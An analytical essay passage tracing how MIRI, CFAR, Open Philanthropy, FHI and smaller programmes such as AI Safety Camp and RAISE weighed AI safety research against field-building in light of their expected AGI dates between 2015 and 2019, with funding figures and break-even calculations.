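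This made it important for MIRI to explain its work well, and the discussion below the essay suggests that its explanations still needed improvement. Someone who had attended a MIRI workshop on decision theory in 2015 said that they could explain one of its ideas at a party but got lost when they tried to write it up. Much of MIRI's knowledge seemed to them to be folklore. An idea that spreads only through workshops can reach only as many people as a few researchers have time to teach. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, agreed that researchers should work hard to explain what they were already doing. She was more doubtful about choosing research because it would be easy to explain, since valuable work might take years to become clear. Cotton-Barratt accepted the distinction but suspected that MIRI spent too little effort on clarity.

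The essay is one person's account of one annual donation, and he knew several of MIRI's staff. But Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before Soares and by then worked at Open Philanthropy, also gave to MIRI that year. He said his reasons were strikingly similar, including his view of how the field had changed.

This reasoning holds whatever MIRI's merits. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt had assumed in 2015, and that linking safety to mainstream AI and developing abstract theory are equally important. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the linking work is on course to receive 50 researcher-years before AGI and the theory 100. An extra researcher-year is then worth twice as much in the linking work. If new funders and laboratories raise that work's total to 400 while theory stays at 100, an extra researcher-year is worth four times as much in theory. The priority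 has reversed even though the expected date of AGI is the same.

This makes it harder to infer people's timelines from what they did. A donor who moved from field-building to research between 2014 and 2016 might have come to expect AGI sooner, or might have noticed that other people were now building the field. MIRI's change of plan in 2017 would be just as ambiguous if MIRI hadn't given its reasons.

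## MIRI and CFAR as expected dates moved closer, 2016 to 2019

By April 2017, MIRI's senior staff thought AGI was more likely to come soon than they had the previous August, and they said this was changing their plans. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) is the clearest record of an AI safety organisation connecting its choice of work to when it expected AGI to arrive.

Much of the evidence MIRI cited was about people and money. AI research had become more exciting and better funded, so MIRI expected more of the most talented people in this generation and the next to go into it. DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory had made AGI their stated goal, more researchers were willing to discuss general intelligence, and the groups associated with AGI looked more clearly profitable.

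MIRI also cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Within months, AlphaGo went from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best. MIRI was struck by how few obstacles existing techniques had met when DeepMind scaled them up, and did not think the improvement had involved a large conceptual advance. It lowered its estimate of how many breakthroughs AI would need to rival people in other areas.

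AlphaGo is the more disputed evidence. Yann LeCun, who founded Facebook's AI laboratory, thought it was wrong to treat the program as significant progress towards general intelligence. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn from millions of games against itself, and most human work offers no similar way to learn. The evidence about people and money is harder to dismiss, because extra researchers and computers bring AGI closer even if the investors who pay for them are wrong about how close it is.

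MIRI's researchers disagreed about when AGI would arrive, but on average they thought it moderately more likely to be developed before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. Collectively, they still saw a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have developed it by then. MIRI did not publish percentages for these estimates.

Cotton-Barratt had also put the line between early and late AGI at roughly 2035. With the FHI researchers' median estimates for everything except likelihood, his growth model favours work on early AGI when its probability exceeds 25%, and his direct-value model does so above about 6%. A rise from 20% to 30% would therefore have reversed the growth model's result, but a rise from 30% to 40% would not have changed either result.

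The new forecast has even less bearing on whether to recruit. With the inputs from the original break-even example, outreach in early 2017 would overtake a year of research by about mid-2026, and by 2035 it would have produced nearly eight researcher-years. A higher chance of AGI in the early 2030s is therefore no reason to stop recruiting, though a higher chance before 2026 would be. MIRI did not say how much the chance of AGI before 2026 had risen.

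### What MIRI changed

MIRI concluded from its new forecast that its relationships with existing groups in the field mattered more, because if AGI came sooner, fewer important newcomers would have time to enter and the existing groups would have more influence. It also concluded that shorter timelines changed which research was likely to produce useful results in time, and made AGI more likely to resemble the machine learning of 2017.

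| Change in 2017 | MIRI's explanation |
|---|---|
| Soares spent less time on management and general communication, and more on research | An example of acting faster on both conclusions |
| Outreach aimed mainly at OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI and Open Philanthropy | Fewer newcomers before AGI, though *Concrete Problems* had already prompted a shift |
| Exploratory research kept private until at least late 2017 | Publishing might bring AGI slightly closer, and researchers could think without weighing the risks of each result |
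| Software engineers to join the research team | Faster testing of safety ideas related to machine learning |
| Smaller events budget | More internal retreats, and fewer events like the 2015 workshops and the 2016 colloquium |

Expected dates explain only part of this. Alignment research was MIRI's top priority, but it already had been in August 2016. MIRI said it had already been moving in both directions for various reasons and was now moving faster and more confidently. For example, after *Concrete Problems* came out, it had cut its general outreach to AI researchers and spent more time working with people it knew at the leading laboratories. It would probably have continued doing this without the new forecast, but more slowly.

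The smaller events budget is the change most relevant to the choice between field-building and research, but MIRI did not connect it to AGI dates. MIRI had decided after the 2016 colloquium to make future events shorter and more focused, which could explain some of the reduction. It was still growing overall. It planned to spend between $2.1 million and $2.5 million in 2017, up from $1.75 million in 2016, and had just hired two researchers.

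MIRI chose research that might pay off before 2035 because it was adapting to an arrival date for AGI that it could not control, but it withheld results because it was trying not to bring that date forward. It wanted other research groups to adopt a similar norm of withholding results that might hasten AGI unless they had strong reasons to share them.

But publications had been one of MIRI's ways of attracting newcomers. Soares expected fewer new public results in 2017 than in either of the two previous years. On a five-point scale, he predicted a 2 for logical uncertainty and a related problem, which he had scored at 5 in both 2015 and 2016. He predicted another 3 for decision theory and a 1 in each of the three remaining areas. Privacy was part of the reason, but he also considered how many hours MIRI would spend on each area and how hard he expected progress to be. MIRI still planned to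 publish more accessible introductions to some of its work.

### Acting before people agree

In October 2017, Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay about why people fail to prepare for AGI. He drew on a psychology experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two people pretending to be calm usually did nothing. Yudkowsky thought the students were afraid of looking foolish rather than of wasting effort. A fire alarm helps because it makes leaving socially acceptable, and he argued that nothing will do the same for AGI.

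He was replying partly to people who wanted to start later because they thought AGI was still too far away for useful work. He pointed them to problems researchers could already work on, including those in *Concrete Problems* and in MIRI's machine learning agenda.

Yudkowsky's argument does not require short timelines. Someone who cannot tell whether AGI is ten or fifty years away has a reason to start preparing either way. The argument also does not favour research over recruitment, because a field that waits for general agreement will be late both to train people and to study the problem. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt raised the same fear of looking foolish.

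### Faster hiring

In its December 2017 fundraising post, MIRI (2017) referred donors to Yudkowsky's essay and the April strategy for its new views. It said it had begun several new lines of research because its view of the strategic situation had changed. Since 2015, MIRI had wanted to do this once it could support a larger team, and by December 2017 it could. It had raised about $3.16 million that year, including $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy and a single donation of $1.01 million. Either the new forecast or the new money could explain why MIRI acted when it did.

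MIRI had previously intended to grow slowly to between 13 and 17 research staff and then stop. It now wanted to grow faster and hoped to hire about ten more within two years, most of them software engineers. It expected its budget to rise from about $1.9 million in 2017 to $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. The 2017 figure was below plan because more researchers had left than MIRI expected. As its timelines shortened, MIRI recruited more people for its own research and did less to attract people to the field in general.

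Engineers were also easier to find. MIRI still wanted pure researchers who could work very independently, but it could now also use good programmers to carry out experiments. One of the first two engineers it hired, Nick Tarleton, had worked with MIRI at the first summer fellows programme in 2015. He might have joined anyway, but his case suggests that some of the earlier outreach helped MIRI hire within about two years.

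In the fundraising post, MIRI also explained why it cared so much about a few leading groups. It thought the most likely route to a good outcome was for one careful project to build a limited AGI and use it to end the period of greatest danger. The project would need a technical lead large enough to leave time for safety, and a thorough understanding of how its system worked. MIRI expected that most approaches to AGI would require delays of several years to make safe afterwards, so it wanted to learn which designs would be easiest to align and to share its findings with leading developers.

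If this is right, ten researchers the leading developer trusts might achieve more than several hundred without contact with it, and the size of the field is a poor measure of progress. But the plan could fail even if MIRI's research succeeded, because the developers might not listen or might be too rushed to change their designs. MIRI admitted that no existing project met its conditions.

### Private research and the computer science workshops

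In its November 2018 update on research directions, MIRI said it would keep most new results private unless staff specifically decided to release them, usually because they expected publication to help safety. This arrangement had begun with one exploratory programme and now covered most of MIRI's work.

This made it much harder to recruit through publications, because mathematicians could no longer read MIRI's latest results to decide whether to join. Candidates had to rely more on what they learned from its staff in person. From 2018, MIRI ran AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops with CFAR, where programmers and computer scientists spent several days discussing AI risk with MIRI staff and practising CFAR's reasoning techniques. MIRI used the workshops to look for people to hire.

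The break-even formula shows why an organisation with short timelines might keep running such events. Suppose a year of organisers' time brings in 0.4 researchers who would not otherwise have joined, which is slightly below the most pessimistic estimate given earlier for MIRI's 2015 programmes. If those researchers become useful after one year, the workshops break even in about three years. If they take eight years, which might be typical of undergraduates, the workshops break even in about ten. Someone who expects AGI in eight years could therefore drop student outreach but keep recruiting experienced engineers.

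Privacy does little harm on this calculation. If the engineers recruit nobody else, the break-even point moves only from about 3 years to 3.5. It does much more harm to a field that needs several decades of compounding growth, as Ord's did.

The formula leaves out how hard it is to choose people. An engineer who can help MIRI after a year can help an AI company just as quickly, and the AIRCS participant mentioned earlier went to OpenAI to build more capable AI. Careful selection reduces that risk but also lowers the number of recruits. If a workshop needed five years of organisers' time for each new researcher, it would take five years to break even, even if recruits started useful work immediately, unless they brought in others.

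### CFAR's turn to AI safety

CFAR changed direction in December 2016, four months before MIRI published its new strategy. It had previously presented itself as neutral between causes, teaching people to reason better whatever their goals. Salamon (2016) announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that it would concentrate on the fairly small groups of people working on existential risk. She thought AI safety was held back more by the quality of people's collective reasoning than by the number who said they supported it.

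CFAR planned to focus on students, researchers and managers in machine learning, effective altruists choosing careers where they could do the most good, and rationality enthusiasts. It did not want to persuade them of its own opinions. Salamon said nobody yet had opinions worth copying on how to make AI safe, so spreading good habits of thought would be more useful.

Her announcement gives no expected date for AGI. She came closest when she wrote that general AI would be enormously important if someone invented it "at some point". Her reasoning would have applied equally well if AGI were expected in 2075. The announcement came during the months when MIRI's senior staff were revising their forecast, and Salamon was on MIRI's board, so she may well have known of their thinking. But the shared timing is weak evidence that expected AGI dates influenced CFAR.

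She gave other explanations in CFAR's follow-up nine days later. She regretted how she had treated two colleagues who had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organisation, and she expected a simpler and clearer mission to make such mistakes less likely. She also promised that participants would hear all the information they might want, including arguments that CFAR's staff thought misleading.

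The change in CFAR's mission was smaller than it first appeared. Zolayvar (2016), in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, described the new mission as only partly about AI safety. Salamon disliked the question and suggested "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", but admitted she had not yet found a clear way to put it. CFAR kept its general workshops, partly because it needed the income and partly because it wanted an independent community of people who cared about reasoning.

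Some of its critics agreed that AI safety was extremely important and wanted CFAR to remain neutral for that reason, because they thought neutrality would bring in people whom an open focus on AI might put off. One former participant said he had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI. Another worried that teachers who all cared about AI risk would come to favour methods of reasoning that led their students to the same view. At least two donors said they would stop giving.

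A reader who was undecided about the change may have given the best evidence for CFAR's older approach. He credited volunteers inspired by CFAR with helping FLI hold the conference that led to Musk's $10 million gift. If he was right, some of CFAR's most valuable contributions to AI safety came from training people before it made AI safety its official focus. Another reader defended the narrower mission, arguing that people can plan together more easily when they know that everyone around them is committed to AI safety.

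Short timelines would strengthen the case for focusing training on people who already work on AI, since they can apply better reasoning immediately, while a lawyer or a student might take years to move into the field. CFAR's mission statement promised training to "a small number of people" whom it thought unusually well placed to help the world. This is consistent with short timelines, but also with Ord's warning that a movement can lose quality by growing too quickly, which applies regardless of when AGI arrives.

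FHI considered short timelines more directly. In its update for the first quarter of 2017, FHI (2017) reported that Bostrom had started a project on strategic issues, including what the AI safety community could do if AGI came soon. He need not have expected this, because a small chance of a very difficult situation might justify one researcher's time. FHI's spending plans included no similar response. It had received about £1.7 million from Open Philanthropy, planned three new hires, and said further donations would expand its research on machine learning, technical safety and AI strategy.

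### Jessica Taylor's criticism

Some people thought the talk of short timelines was unreliable. Jessica Taylor, who had led MIRI's machine-learning agenda, argued in a 2019 essay that it had become a kind of scam, because people in AI had incentives to exaggerate how soon AGI would arrive.

The most obvious incentive was money. In 2009, the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted that he would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union committed €1.3 billion to the project, but according to Taylor, many people considered it a failure by 2013. She also cited a Japanese attempt in the 1980s to create AI with parallel logic programming, which cost about $400 million and achieved little. She saw a similar pattern in the fear that a rival would build AGI first, which people used to justify faster development and private discussion of strategy.

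Taylor thought the treatment of critics made the problem worse. AI researchers had shunned Hubert Dreyfus after he argued in 1965 that their methods could not produce general intelligence. She believed that people were responding to the manner and claims to originality of Gary Marcus, a more recent critic of deep learning, when they should have answered his arguments. One researcher she quoted objected that she had taken his remark out of context, and she added his correction to the essay.

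Scott Alexander, among the first to reply, thought Taylor was treating honest but biased reasoning as fraud. He also pointed out that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, while many of the people she criticised were professors. Another reader answered that nonprofits and universities also benefit when people believe a technology is dangerous, since they can offer advice on managing it.

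Alexander's other objection was that someone could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. Other readers gave some reasons to expect that bias. Prominent AI researchers mostly said that AGI was far away, and those who remembered earlier collapses in AI funding had good reason to avoid raising expectations. People therefore had incentives to favour both short and long timelines, and nobody in the discussion showed which incentives were stronger.

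The technical disagreement was more specific. In notes she shared with the essay, Taylor gave a 99% probability that the number of lifetimes of experience needed to train a human-level AI would be more than 10,000 times the number of games of Go needed to train AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. Christiano put the probability closer to 50% and could not see what justified her confidence. A person's view on this question would affect their timelines much more than a general suspicion of people who need funding would.

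Privacy made such disagreements hard to settle. One MIRI employee, speaking for himself, argued that someone who expects AGI soon because two technologies fit together well cannot explain this without helping others combine them. Another reader suggested that researchers could still publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of their reasoning they were withholding. MIRI had done less in 2017. It gave some of its evidence and the direction its forecast had moved, but outsiders could not tell whether it had moved by five percentage points or twenty.

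Readers also discussed whether people were confusing what they planned for with what they expected. One cited Cotton-Barratt's 2015 paper, which gives reasons to work on early AGI even when late AGI is more likely. An organisation that follows this advice may seem to outsiders to be sure AGI is near. Another warned that people should estimate how likely each outcome is before deciding how much it matters, since otherwise the stakes may influence the forecast.

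One comment suggests that expected dates affected everyday decisions more than organisations' published plans show. The commenter said that people in the community very often answered long-term proposals with "but timelines are short", meaning that AGI would come in 5 to 25 years. He thought that most of them were not making ten-year plans either. This is one person's impression, but if it is accurate, people were rejecting projects that had plenty of time to pay off. With the 2017 outreach numbers above, a project breaks even in under ten years.

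One reader who had shared the scepticism of Taylor's essay wrote about six years later that she had greatly underestimated the practical effects of AI. Taylor had also cited a survey to show how far the exaggeration had spread. In it, 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, a period that runs until 2029.

### How MIRI's new research turned out

MIRI stopped making the programme its main effort after about four years. Malo Bourgon, who became its chief executive in 2023, describes 2017 to 2020 as a period when MIRI focused on engineering-heavy alignment research. Bourgon quotes Soares's December 2020 verdict that this push had "largely failed", in the sense that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans while supporting the research on a smaller scale.

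This does not show that MIRI chose badly in 2017. It had warned donors that most of the things it tried would not work, and a programme with a small chance of solving the problem might still have been a good bet. But the break-even calculations count a year of research as one unit regardless of what it produces. If MIRI's research produced much less than one useful unit per year, outreach would have overtaken it sooner than the formula implies, as long as the recruits' own research went better.

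The privacy policy makes this hard to judge, because outsiders cannot see most of what MIRI tried or tell how much it learned. Researchers elsewhere also cannot learn from its failures. Recruitment may still have had some benefit, since engineers who learned about alignment through MIRI could take that knowledge elsewhere. MIRI later sent many researchers and engineers who did not fit its own unusual work to Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

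By autumn 2023, MIRI's timelines were even shorter. In a poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate was nine years until AGI and the mean was 14.6, with one person estimating 52. This time MIRI prioritized policy and public communication over research. In 2017 it had thought research might pay off before AGI arrived, but by 2023 it doubted that alignment researchers could succeed in time unless governments delayed AGI.

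The new outreach was aimed at policymakers and the public, whereas the 2015 workshops had been for potential researchers. A government that agreed to stop the most dangerous projects could help immediately, without years of training. Expected AGI dates were again only part of the explanation. After ChatGPT was released, the public and policymakers had also responded to warnings about AI much better than MIRI expected.

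## Scholarships, fellowships and training camps, 2016 to 2019

While MIRI narrowed its outreach, Open Philanthropy made growing the field its main aim in AI safety. It also published a forecast of when advanced AI might arrive and explained what difference the forecast made.

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He meant AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AGI would probably qualify, but so might a system that only sped up one important science, or a surveillance technology powerful enough to remake society. He therefore presumably thought AGI itself was somewhat less likely in the same period.

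He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would give a figure of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%. He gave little weight to surveys. The most cited AI researchers had given 2024 as their 10% year, but he thought they had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long technical discussions about the remaining obstacles with three friends in machine learning, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He warned that all three were early in their careers and were not a representative sample. They had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so Open Philanthropy's forecast and a research agenda it wanted to fund came partly from the same people.

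### What the forecast changed

In his second post on the subject that year, Karnofsky wrote that if he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, AI risk would still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but with a lower priority. He considered a 20-year deadline urgent for a philanthropist because philanthropy often takes decades to pay off, especially when it supports the growth of a field. The higher priority meant more time from senior staff, which was scarcer than money at Open Philanthropy.

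The date also changed his opinion of direct research. He had given a lot of weight to the argument that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that present technical work would be irrelevant, which is close to what Ord called nearsightedness. A real chance of transformative AI within 20 years weakened this argument in the cases he most wanted to prepare for. But he had also talked to more people about open technical problems and come to think that a lot of work was worth doing whatever the date.

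His case for recruitment depended much less on the date. He thought transformative AI might well be more than a century away, and that the first research Open Philanthropy paid for might prove useless. Even then, the field would have more people with strong technical backgrounds who had thought about the risks and could move to better problems later. He expected recruitment to work best if these people did good, plausibly useful research in the meantime, since it is hard to build a research community without concrete problems to work on. He planned to fund both research and recruitment, and listed fellowships under "pipeline building".

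With the FHI researchers' other estimates, Karnofsky's 10% would favour early work in Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model but not in his growth model. (The 10% was a minimum, so his best guess may have been high enough for both.)

He also had some evidence that recruits were available. Open Philanthropy asked to talk to 35 AI researchers it did not know well, looking particularly for sceptics, and spoke with 25. About three quarters were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. Most had not thought much about the risks, and fewer were strongly sceptical than he had expected, though a few prominent people who might have been sceptical declined to talk. If most researchers had never considered the question, offering them funding and a clear problem might interest quite a few.

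### Dewey's strategy

Daniel Dewey, who had worked on AI safety at FHI, ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk by 2017. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk to effective altruists, Dewey (2017) described the programme's strategy as field-building. He thought the arrival of transformative AI was much more likely to go well if professionals had spent years criticising each other's work than if it came as a surprise and hardly anyone had worked on the risks full-time.

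He also argued on practical grounds that although funders cannot run several experiments on the long-run future to see which grants helped, they can track whether a field is growing and improving. But headcount is much easier to measure than quality, so a funder who tracks growth may pay for the dilution that Ord and Bostrom worried about.

Dewey still saw more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He gave a fixed year so that the forecast would not always be 20 years away. He thought Open Philanthropy could make the most difference if AI came that early, so a major test for its grants was whether the work would be useful if AGI arrived within about 20 years.

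Field-building that takes years can still pass this test. A student who began a five-year PhD in 2018 would finish in 2023, with 13 years left before 2036. Even a 16-year-old could train for a decade and have nine years left. The test probably mattered more for choosing research topics, since it favours problems that arise in systems like those of 2017.

Dewey thought academic field-building would obviously pay off over many decades. He argued that it was also one of the best ways to prepare for short timelines, because machine learning PhD students already have many of the skills they need and can start on safety problems immediately.

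A research field needs professors who can supervise students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where they can meet. Each is hard to get without the others, and Dewey hoped money could supply all three together. Open Philanthropy had made large grants to Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley and to Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal. It had also held a workshop for academics it funded or might fund. Until then it had mostly supported students through their professors.

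He was much less sure how to build a field of AI strategy, the study of how governments and companies should respond to advanced AI. Machine learning departments already contained people who could do technical safety research, but no department combined geopolitics, technology policy and working knowledge of AI. Open Philanthropy's strategy grants were therefore small experiments, apart from its support for FHI. Field-building in strategy probably also took longer to produce results, because a funder first had to find out which skills were useful.

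Dewey said that if alignment proved easier than expected, having built the field would still be "pretty good". That judgment leaves out what else the money and the students could have done, and it assumes that students who learn about advanced AI do not go on to speed up its development.

### The AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy chose seven PhD students from more than 180 applicants for the first class of the Open Phil AI Fellowship, in May 2018. It looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term effects of AI central to their research. Fellows could decide for themselves which research was most valuable, and Open Philanthropy planned to bring them together once or twice a year.

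Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) puts the cost of supporting seven fellows at about $1,245,000 over five years. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018), from the foundation that paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, puts the cost for the same fellows at about $1,135,000. Neither announcement explains the $110,000 difference, but one figure is probably a revised estimate, since Open Philanthropy cites uncertainty about future tuition and exchange rates.

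The 2019 class had eight students from more than 175 applicants. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) and Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) both list about $2,325,000 in funding over five years. The average award rose from about $178,000 in 2018 to $291,000, which may be partly because some of the 2018 fellows were well into their doctorates.

In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave two other AI researchers about $159,000 over two years for tuition, living costs and travel. It described these scholarships as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety by supporting early-career researchers who shared its values. None of the fellowship or scholarship announcements gives a date for AGI. The fellowship announcements say only that AI "may eventually" change civilisation as much as the industrial revolution did.

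The fellows already had research experience. Chris Maddison, in the 2018 class, was a research scientist at DeepMind and a founding member of the AlphaGo project. Noam Brown had built Libratus, the first AI to beat top professionals at no-limit poker. Aditi Raghunathan worked on making machine learning provably reliable, and Smitha Milli, in the 2019 class, worked on learning what people want when they do not act rationally. Most of them would surely have finished their doctorates without the award. The fellowship could mainly affect what they studied and whom they met, so its cost per year of safety research depends on how much it changed their plans.

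The 2018 awards come to about $36,000 per fellow per year. If an award moved half of a fellow's time to safety research that would not otherwise have happened, each extra year of such research cost about $71,000. If it moved a tenth, each extra year cost about $356,000. Both fractions are invented for illustration. At the higher 2019 cost, the figures are $116,000 and $581,000. A year of an FHI researcher's time had cost far less than $356,000 in 2014, so the fellowship was a good way to buy research only if it changed fellows' plans substantially. It might still have been worthwhile if the fellows later became professors with students.

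### Camps, courses and small grants

AI Safety Camp was much cheaper. Linda Linsefors, a physicist who wanted colleagues to do safety research with, began talking about the idea at a conference in November 2017. She and a few other volunteers ran the first camp in Gran Canaria in April 2018. According to the organisers' 2018 report, 32 people applied and 25 got places, but four could not come. The other 21 formed five teams, prepared online for about six weeks and then spent ten days together on research projects they had chosen.

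The camp's organisers wanted to turn people who were already worried about AI into active researchers, and did not try to persuade anyone else. They also wanted to save experts' time, since few experts were free to train newcomers, but many senior researchers were still slow to answer requests for advice. The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 per participant, excluding the volunteers' labour and some things they paid for themselves. Most of the volunteers were exhausted afterwards and did not want to run another camp soon. Some of the participants organised the next one, in Prague that October.

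Road to AI Safety Excellence (RAISE) tried to reach many more people with an online course. Mati_Roy, Ruby and colleagues explain in *Road To AI Safety Excellence* that the field had only about 100 researchers and was short of talent. More than 80 people volunteered to write material, but most did not turn up consistently, so RAISE began paying people instead. For its first year or so, it could afford about one low-paid member of staff and never had more than two months' funding. It grew to about four staff after moving to a hotel in Blackpool that gave researchers free accommodation.

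RAISE closed in June 2019, after about two years. *RAISE post-mortem* (2019), by RAISE's founder, reports that a major safety organisation had stopped funding the project and that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, had turned it down. The funders liked the aim but did not think the course was coming together. Someone in the field also told him that AI safety needed to grow in quality more than in quantity. He later noticed that a successful course from Cambridge had used existing readings, which was far quicker than writing new ones.

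When a reader asked why the project had seemed a good idea, the founder recalled visiting Berkeley around the time it began and hearing of a new prediction that the singularity, when machines far surpass people, was only 15 years away. He felt he had no choice but to do something. This is rare direct evidence that an expected date led someone to act, and it led him to field-building, contrary to a simple reading of the timing argument. He also gave other reasons, including that he had underestimated the work involved, and said he was not very good at knowing his own motives.

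The Long-Term Future Fund gave $875,150 to 21 recipients in its spring 2019 round. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) gives the managers' reasoning and often their doubts. AI Safety Camp received $25,000 for a third camp, near Madrid. Oliver Habryka, the manager who recommended it, had heard good things from participants but was not sure he had seen significant results. He liked the idea of supporting Europeans, who had few other ways into the field, but worried that with so few alternatives a weak camp might become the centre of AI safety in Europe and cause lasting problems. Another grantmaker feared that the camp would put off very able people if they had a bad experience or found the other participants less talented.

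The fund also supported individuals, giving Orpheus Lummis $10,000 to study machine learning and AI safety before a PhD, and Alex Turner, a third-year PhD student, $30,000 to spend more time on alignment. Habryka doubted that Turner's research, on how to stop an AI from having large side effects, would solve the central problems. He recommended the grant largely because he admired how Turner had taught himself, working through mathematics textbooks in public and asking for criticism early. He probably would not have recommended it if researchers he trusted had not thought well of the work, and he mentioned dilution of the field as a risk. None of these reasons depends on when AGI arrives. Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) describes a second round that year, which gave $415,697 to 13 recipients, including $23,000 for one person to spend a year improving technical skills.

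FHI and CHAI trained people inside existing research groups. FHI's Research Scholars Programme, which Cotton-Barratt led, gave scholars two years to explore and find a research direction, while CHAI took interns for a few months. An intern who joins an ongoing project may contribute within months. Scholars still choosing a subject will usually take longer, but may be less likely to spend years on the wrong one.

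The lags in this table are rough estimates from participants' backgrounds.

| Programme | Length | Cost | Intake | Likely payoff lag | Stated view on dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fellowship, 2018 | Support over 5 years | $1,245,000 | 7 | Under 2 years | Dewey: over 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 |
| AI Fellowship, 2019 | Support over 5 years | $2,325,000 | 8 | Under 2 years | No new forecast |
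| Open Philanthropy scholarships, 2018 | 2 years | $159,000 | 2 | 1 to 3 years | No new forecast |
| First AI Safety Camp | 6 weeks online and 10 days together | €11,572 | 21 | Months for trained researchers, years for others | None |
| RAISE | Online course, about 2 years in development | 1 to 4 low-paid staff | Open to learners online | Several years | Founder recalled a forecast of 15 years |
| Lummis's self-study grant | Before a PhD | $10,000 | 1 | Several years | None |

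The cost of one 2018 fellowship would have covered roughly 250 places at the first camp. But 250 participants would have formed about 60 teams, all looking for advice from the same few senior researchers. Anyone who decided to stay in the field would still have needed a salary or further training.

### Training first or starting at once

Individuals also had to choose between building capacity and doing research. In November 2018, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode compared doing a PhD with going straight into engineering. One guest, Daniel Ziegler, had left a machine learning PhD at Stanford that might have taken six years, prepared for about six weeks and got a job at OpenAI. In 2019 he was lead author on a paper about training language models from human preferences. 80,000 Hours presented his path as a fast route for strong programmers but still recommended PhDs to people who wanted to lead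 research.

Suppose someone could either start useful engineering work immediately or spend six years on a PhD and then be twice as productive (an invented figure). If she does no safety research during the PhD, her total output overtakes what she would have produced as an engineer after 12 years. If she works on safety at half the engineer's rate while she studies, this happens after nine. For someone deciding in 2018, these dates are 2030 and 2027. It therefore matters both when she expects AGI and whether she chooses a supervisor who will let her work on safety.

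Habryka thought time for study and reflection could be exceptionally important for people entering alignment, particularly if an academic career might otherwise push them straight into making AI more capable. But he also praised Turner for starting on open problems long before learning all the mathematics people usually recommend.

After RAISE closed, its founder took a job as a software developer at a bank and planned to spend five to ten years building money, skills and a better idea of what was needed. He guessed that his most useful years would come in his forties. The plan was much like Ord's advice on self-improvement, but it fit badly with the forecast that had once spurred him on. If the singularity came in about 2032, ten years of preparation from 2019 would leave him only three to use it. One reader also warned that it is hard to stay motivated for so long.

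### What became of the participants

Within about a month of the first camp, Paul Christiano had agreed to fund one team's further work, another team was writing a paper, and a third had written a blog post and was preparing code to share. At least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety, and eight more reported greater motivation or confidence. The organisers' goal was for at least three people to get funding or a research job within a year, and they counted it as met. But many participants were already junior researchers or had already decided to work on AI safety, so some would probably have got funding or research jobs without the camp.

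Holton and Yagudin (2024) of Arb Research tried to estimate how many participants had changed course because of AI Safety Camp. The camp's organisers commissioned the study, and both of Arb's directors had attended the camp. Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, held online after 2019. Of these, 21 had published on AI or AI safety since the camp but not before, not counting work from their camp projects. After removing people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, Holton and Yagudin found eight who had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

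Holton and Yagudin also surveyed people from every camp. Of 249 people, 24 replied, and four of those said the camp had been pivotal. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the rate is 1.6%, whereas counting all 21 people with new publications gives 21%. Holton and Yagudin estimated the rate at 5 to 10%, at a cost of about $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher. At that rate, the first camp's 21 participants would include one or two people who would not otherwise have joined the field.

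One or two new researchers would be a good return for €11,572. Even if organising the camp took a full year of work, one new researcher, once fully trained, would make up for that time in about a year. But the estimate leaves out research quality, which Holton and Yagudin could not measure. One excellent researcher may contribute more than ten average ones, so two camps with the same conversion rate could differ greatly in value.

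Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, used mostly public information to look at 23 grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Some of these grants were for subjects other than AI safety.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
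| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) therefore did at least as well as expected. If the six with unknown results did too, the share would be 74%. Sempere first suspected that the missing results meant failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

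People with experience of the kind of work they proposed did noticeably better. This is a reason to start work before asking for money, though only people with savings or spare time can easily do that. It may also mean that the fund was best at picking people who least needed its money. Robert Miles, who received $39,000 for videos about AI alignment, already had an audience. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere judged the grant a success, but nobody knew how many viewers had become researchers.

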